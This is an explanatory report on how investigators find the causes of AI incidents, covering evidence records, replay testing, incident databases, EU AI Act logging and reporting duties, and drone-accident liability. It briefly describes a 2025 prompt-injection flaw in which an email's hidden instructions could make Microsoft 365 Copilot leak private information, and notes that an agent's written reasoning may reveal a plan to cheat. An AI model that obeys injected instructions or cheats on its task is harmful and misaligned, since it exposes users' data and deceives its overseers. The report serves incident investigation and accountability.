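Investigators need records whichever approach they prefer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes into three groups and matches each to the evidence that could confirm it.

System factors are the same every time someone uses the agent. They include its training, its system prompt and its scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are specific to one occasion, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a misleading web page. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in what the agent did, which Ezell and colleagues divide into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. They use "cognitive" only to sort errors and don't assume that an agent thinks like a person.

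The burst pipe could involve all three groups, because the scaffolding didn't check dates, the archive contained an old file, and the model overlooked the date on the page. A different person would probably need to fix each problem.

| Evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and a log of changes | Whether an update introduced the fault, and whether other incidents involve the same version |
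| System prompt, user's prompt and outside text the model received | Whether the agent followed a bad instruction or ignored a good one |
| Tool calls, responses and error messages | Whether the agent misused a tool or the tool gave it bad information |
| Configuration, including scaffolding, random seed and temperature | Whether the surrounding software contributed, and how to reproduce the run |
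| Access to the same model and software | Whether the failure happens again, and which changes prevent it |

To find the cause of a failure, investigators need to know how the AI system was configured, including its prompts and tools, as well as which model it used. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Its developer, xAI, said this happened after someone changed the system prompt. An investigator who knew only the model version would have had no reason to suspect the prompt. Pan and colleagues add that test results apply only to the exact configuration tested, so changing a prompt or tool can make earlier evidence of safety out of date.

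An agent's written reasoning may show a false assumption or even a plan to cheat. This evidence is useful but inconclusive, because the reasoning a model writes down does not always match the process that produced its answer.

Replay is the most direct way to test whether something caused a failure. Investigators run the agent again from the same starting point, then change one element, for example by removing a suspicious email. To do this they need the old model version and saved copies of what each tool returned, since a live website may have changed. But if the agent takes a new step during the replay, there is no record of what the tool would have returned.

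One replay without a failure proves little, because models choose words partly at random. If an agent fails one time in ten, 20 replays will all succeed about 12 percent of the time. Fixing the random seed may not reproduce the run, since batch size also affects the result. Investigators therefore need to compare failure rates over many runs with and without the suspected cause.

Full logs contain private information, so Ezell and colleagues recommend putting a redacted version in the incident report and keeping the rest for investigators who ask. When they wrote, however, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. If an accident is discovered after two months, the logs may no longer exist. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend money.

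Their case study, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, shows why such records are needed. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private information to an attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public notices do not explain why the model followed the instructions. It may have failed to distinguish them from the user's own, or it may have distinguished them and followed them anyway. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the fix dealt with the underlying weakness or only blocked one form of attack.

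### What public databases have to guess

Most public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles and voluntary reports, which rarely include logs, prompts or configurations. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes how experts infer the technical causes of incidents in one of the best-known databases, the AI Incident Database.

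The experts first record what the system was for, which is nearly always clear from the articles. They then look up earlier incidents with similar systems and use these, along with their own knowledge, to infer the likely technology and then the likely cause. They mark each label as "known" or "potential" and explain their choice.

In the first 41 incidents, 51 percent of the labels were only "potential". The share for causes is probably higher, because that figure also includes labels for each system's purpose. Each incident had an average of 1.2 labels for purpose and 6.2 for technology and causes. If all the purpose labels were certain, about 61 percent of the labels for technology and causes were only "potential".

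Marking the uncertainty is good practice, but the method could still repeat earlier mistakes. If experts wrongly blame biased data for one chatbot's failure, that label becomes a reason to suspect biased data when another chatbot fails. Agreement among many entries is then weaker evidence than it appears.

Broad categories also hide differences that matter when fixing a system. Ezell and colleagues mention a chatbot whose offensive remarks the database attributes to "distributional bias". Better records might show, for example, that the instructions given to the people who rated its answers were at fault. They also cite a comparison of two accidents with the same automated vehicle, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign. A database could file both as collisions with the same technical cause.

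Incident databases cannot show how often a system fails, because they don't record how much people use it. If one agent has 20 reported incidents in 10 million hours of work and another has 5 in 1 million, the first has four times as many reports, but the second fails two and a half times as often per hour. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident reports to identify kinds of causes, but not to calculate failure rates. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes the analysis of AI incidents as still in its early stages.

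### What European law requires

Investigators may get some of the missing records because the law requires companies to keep them. The EU AI Act of 2024 requires "high-risk" AI systems to record events automatically, and the companies that supply or use them must keep the logs for at least six months. Suppliers must also report serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

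The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the logging duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The current dates are:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Report serious incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Report serious incidents with high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Keep logs for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
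| Keep logs for high-risk AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The second duty has little effect so far because the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

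Under the reporting rule, a supplier of a high-risk system must report once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It usually has 15 days from learning of the incident, but only 10 for a death and 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It may send an incomplete report first, which is sensible, since L3Harris needed 17 days to explain the air traffic failure publicly.

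To protect evidence, the Act also requires the supplier to inform the authorities before it alters the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. This could conflict with the need for a quick repair, because restoring an old version or changing a prompt may remove the conditions that investigators need to reproduce. Saving a complete copy of the system before repairing it would reduce the conflict.

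The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Office is now the sole supervisor of AI systems built by the same company as their underlying general-purpose model, and will receive reports of serious incidents. The office can also order such companies to explain their systems, provide access to them and retain data. This power could matter more than the general logging duty, because investigators can ask for the specific records they need.

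The authorities still have to decide what counts as an adequate explanation. A draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models called for a "root cause analysis" of serious incidents, but Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that the EU had not described how to conduct one. Without guidance, a company could name the most convenient fault and investigate no further.

### Proving cause after a drone hits a child

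Victims who seek compensation may have to prove a cause themselves. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) uses an invented accident to test how hard this is. A delivery drone checks that its landing spot is clear and starts to descend on a windy, cloudy day. A child from the house next door runs towards it. The drone does not abort the landing properly, seriously injures the child, and then crashes into a parked car.

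What the family has to prove depends on the kind of claim:

| Kind of claim | What the victim must prove |
|---|---|
| Fault | The defendant was careless, and this caused the harm |
| Product liability | The product was defective, and the defect caused the harm |
| Strict liability | A risk for which the defendant is responsible caused the harm |

The drone may have failed to detect the child or reacted too slowly after doing so. The weather may have become too bad for it, or an attacker may have interfered with its sensors. The possible defendants include the drone's maker, the suppliers of its AI components and the delivery company.

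Fernández Llorca and colleagues assume that the family's expert gets the technical documents and the records from the minutes around the accident. The expert could then proceed as follows:

1. Look for the child in the drone's list of moving obstacles. If the child isn't there, this is evidence of a defect or of carelessness, and may support a presumption that it caused the injury.
2. If the child is on the list, examine the wind, the drone's height, its planned route and the commands to its rotors. These may show that the planning or control software failed to avoid the collision.
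3. Check the raw sensor data for signs of interference. Even if the expert finds some, it may be very hard to discover who was responsible.

A missing entry in the obstacle list does not prove that the missed detection caused the collision, because the collision might have happened anyway. Suppose the drone needs 1.5 seconds to stop descending, and the child arrived one second after coming into view. Even perfect detection would not have prevented the injury. The expert therefore has to work out what the drone could have done in the time available.

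The cause of a drone accident is harder to find if the drone has an end-to-end design, in which one network turns sensor data directly into rotor commands. Any intermediate results may be unavailable or unreadable. Fernández Llorca and colleagues conclude that an expert might then find correlations with several possible causes but be unable to establish a clear causal link to any of them.

The manufacturer, as defendant, can also use replay to show that the same drone aborts its landing safely when only the weather is slightly different. This is weak evidence of a sound design, since a drone that aborts 95 of every 100 landings it should abort still fails on five. But it makes the family's case harder, because they have to explain why the failure happened on this occasion.

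The AI Act's duties would not apply directly to this drone because the Act, as amended, leaves aircraft and some other products mostly to the laws for their own sectors. The European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes aviation rules, so those rules may include similar logging duties.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues called for rules that would make proof easier for victims. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, does so for claims about defective products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, a victim who shows that a defect and its link to the harm are likely can ask the court to presume both. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that no drone could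 have stopped in time. The directive does not cover claims that the delivery company was careless, and the Commission withdrew a separate proposal for such claims in 2025.
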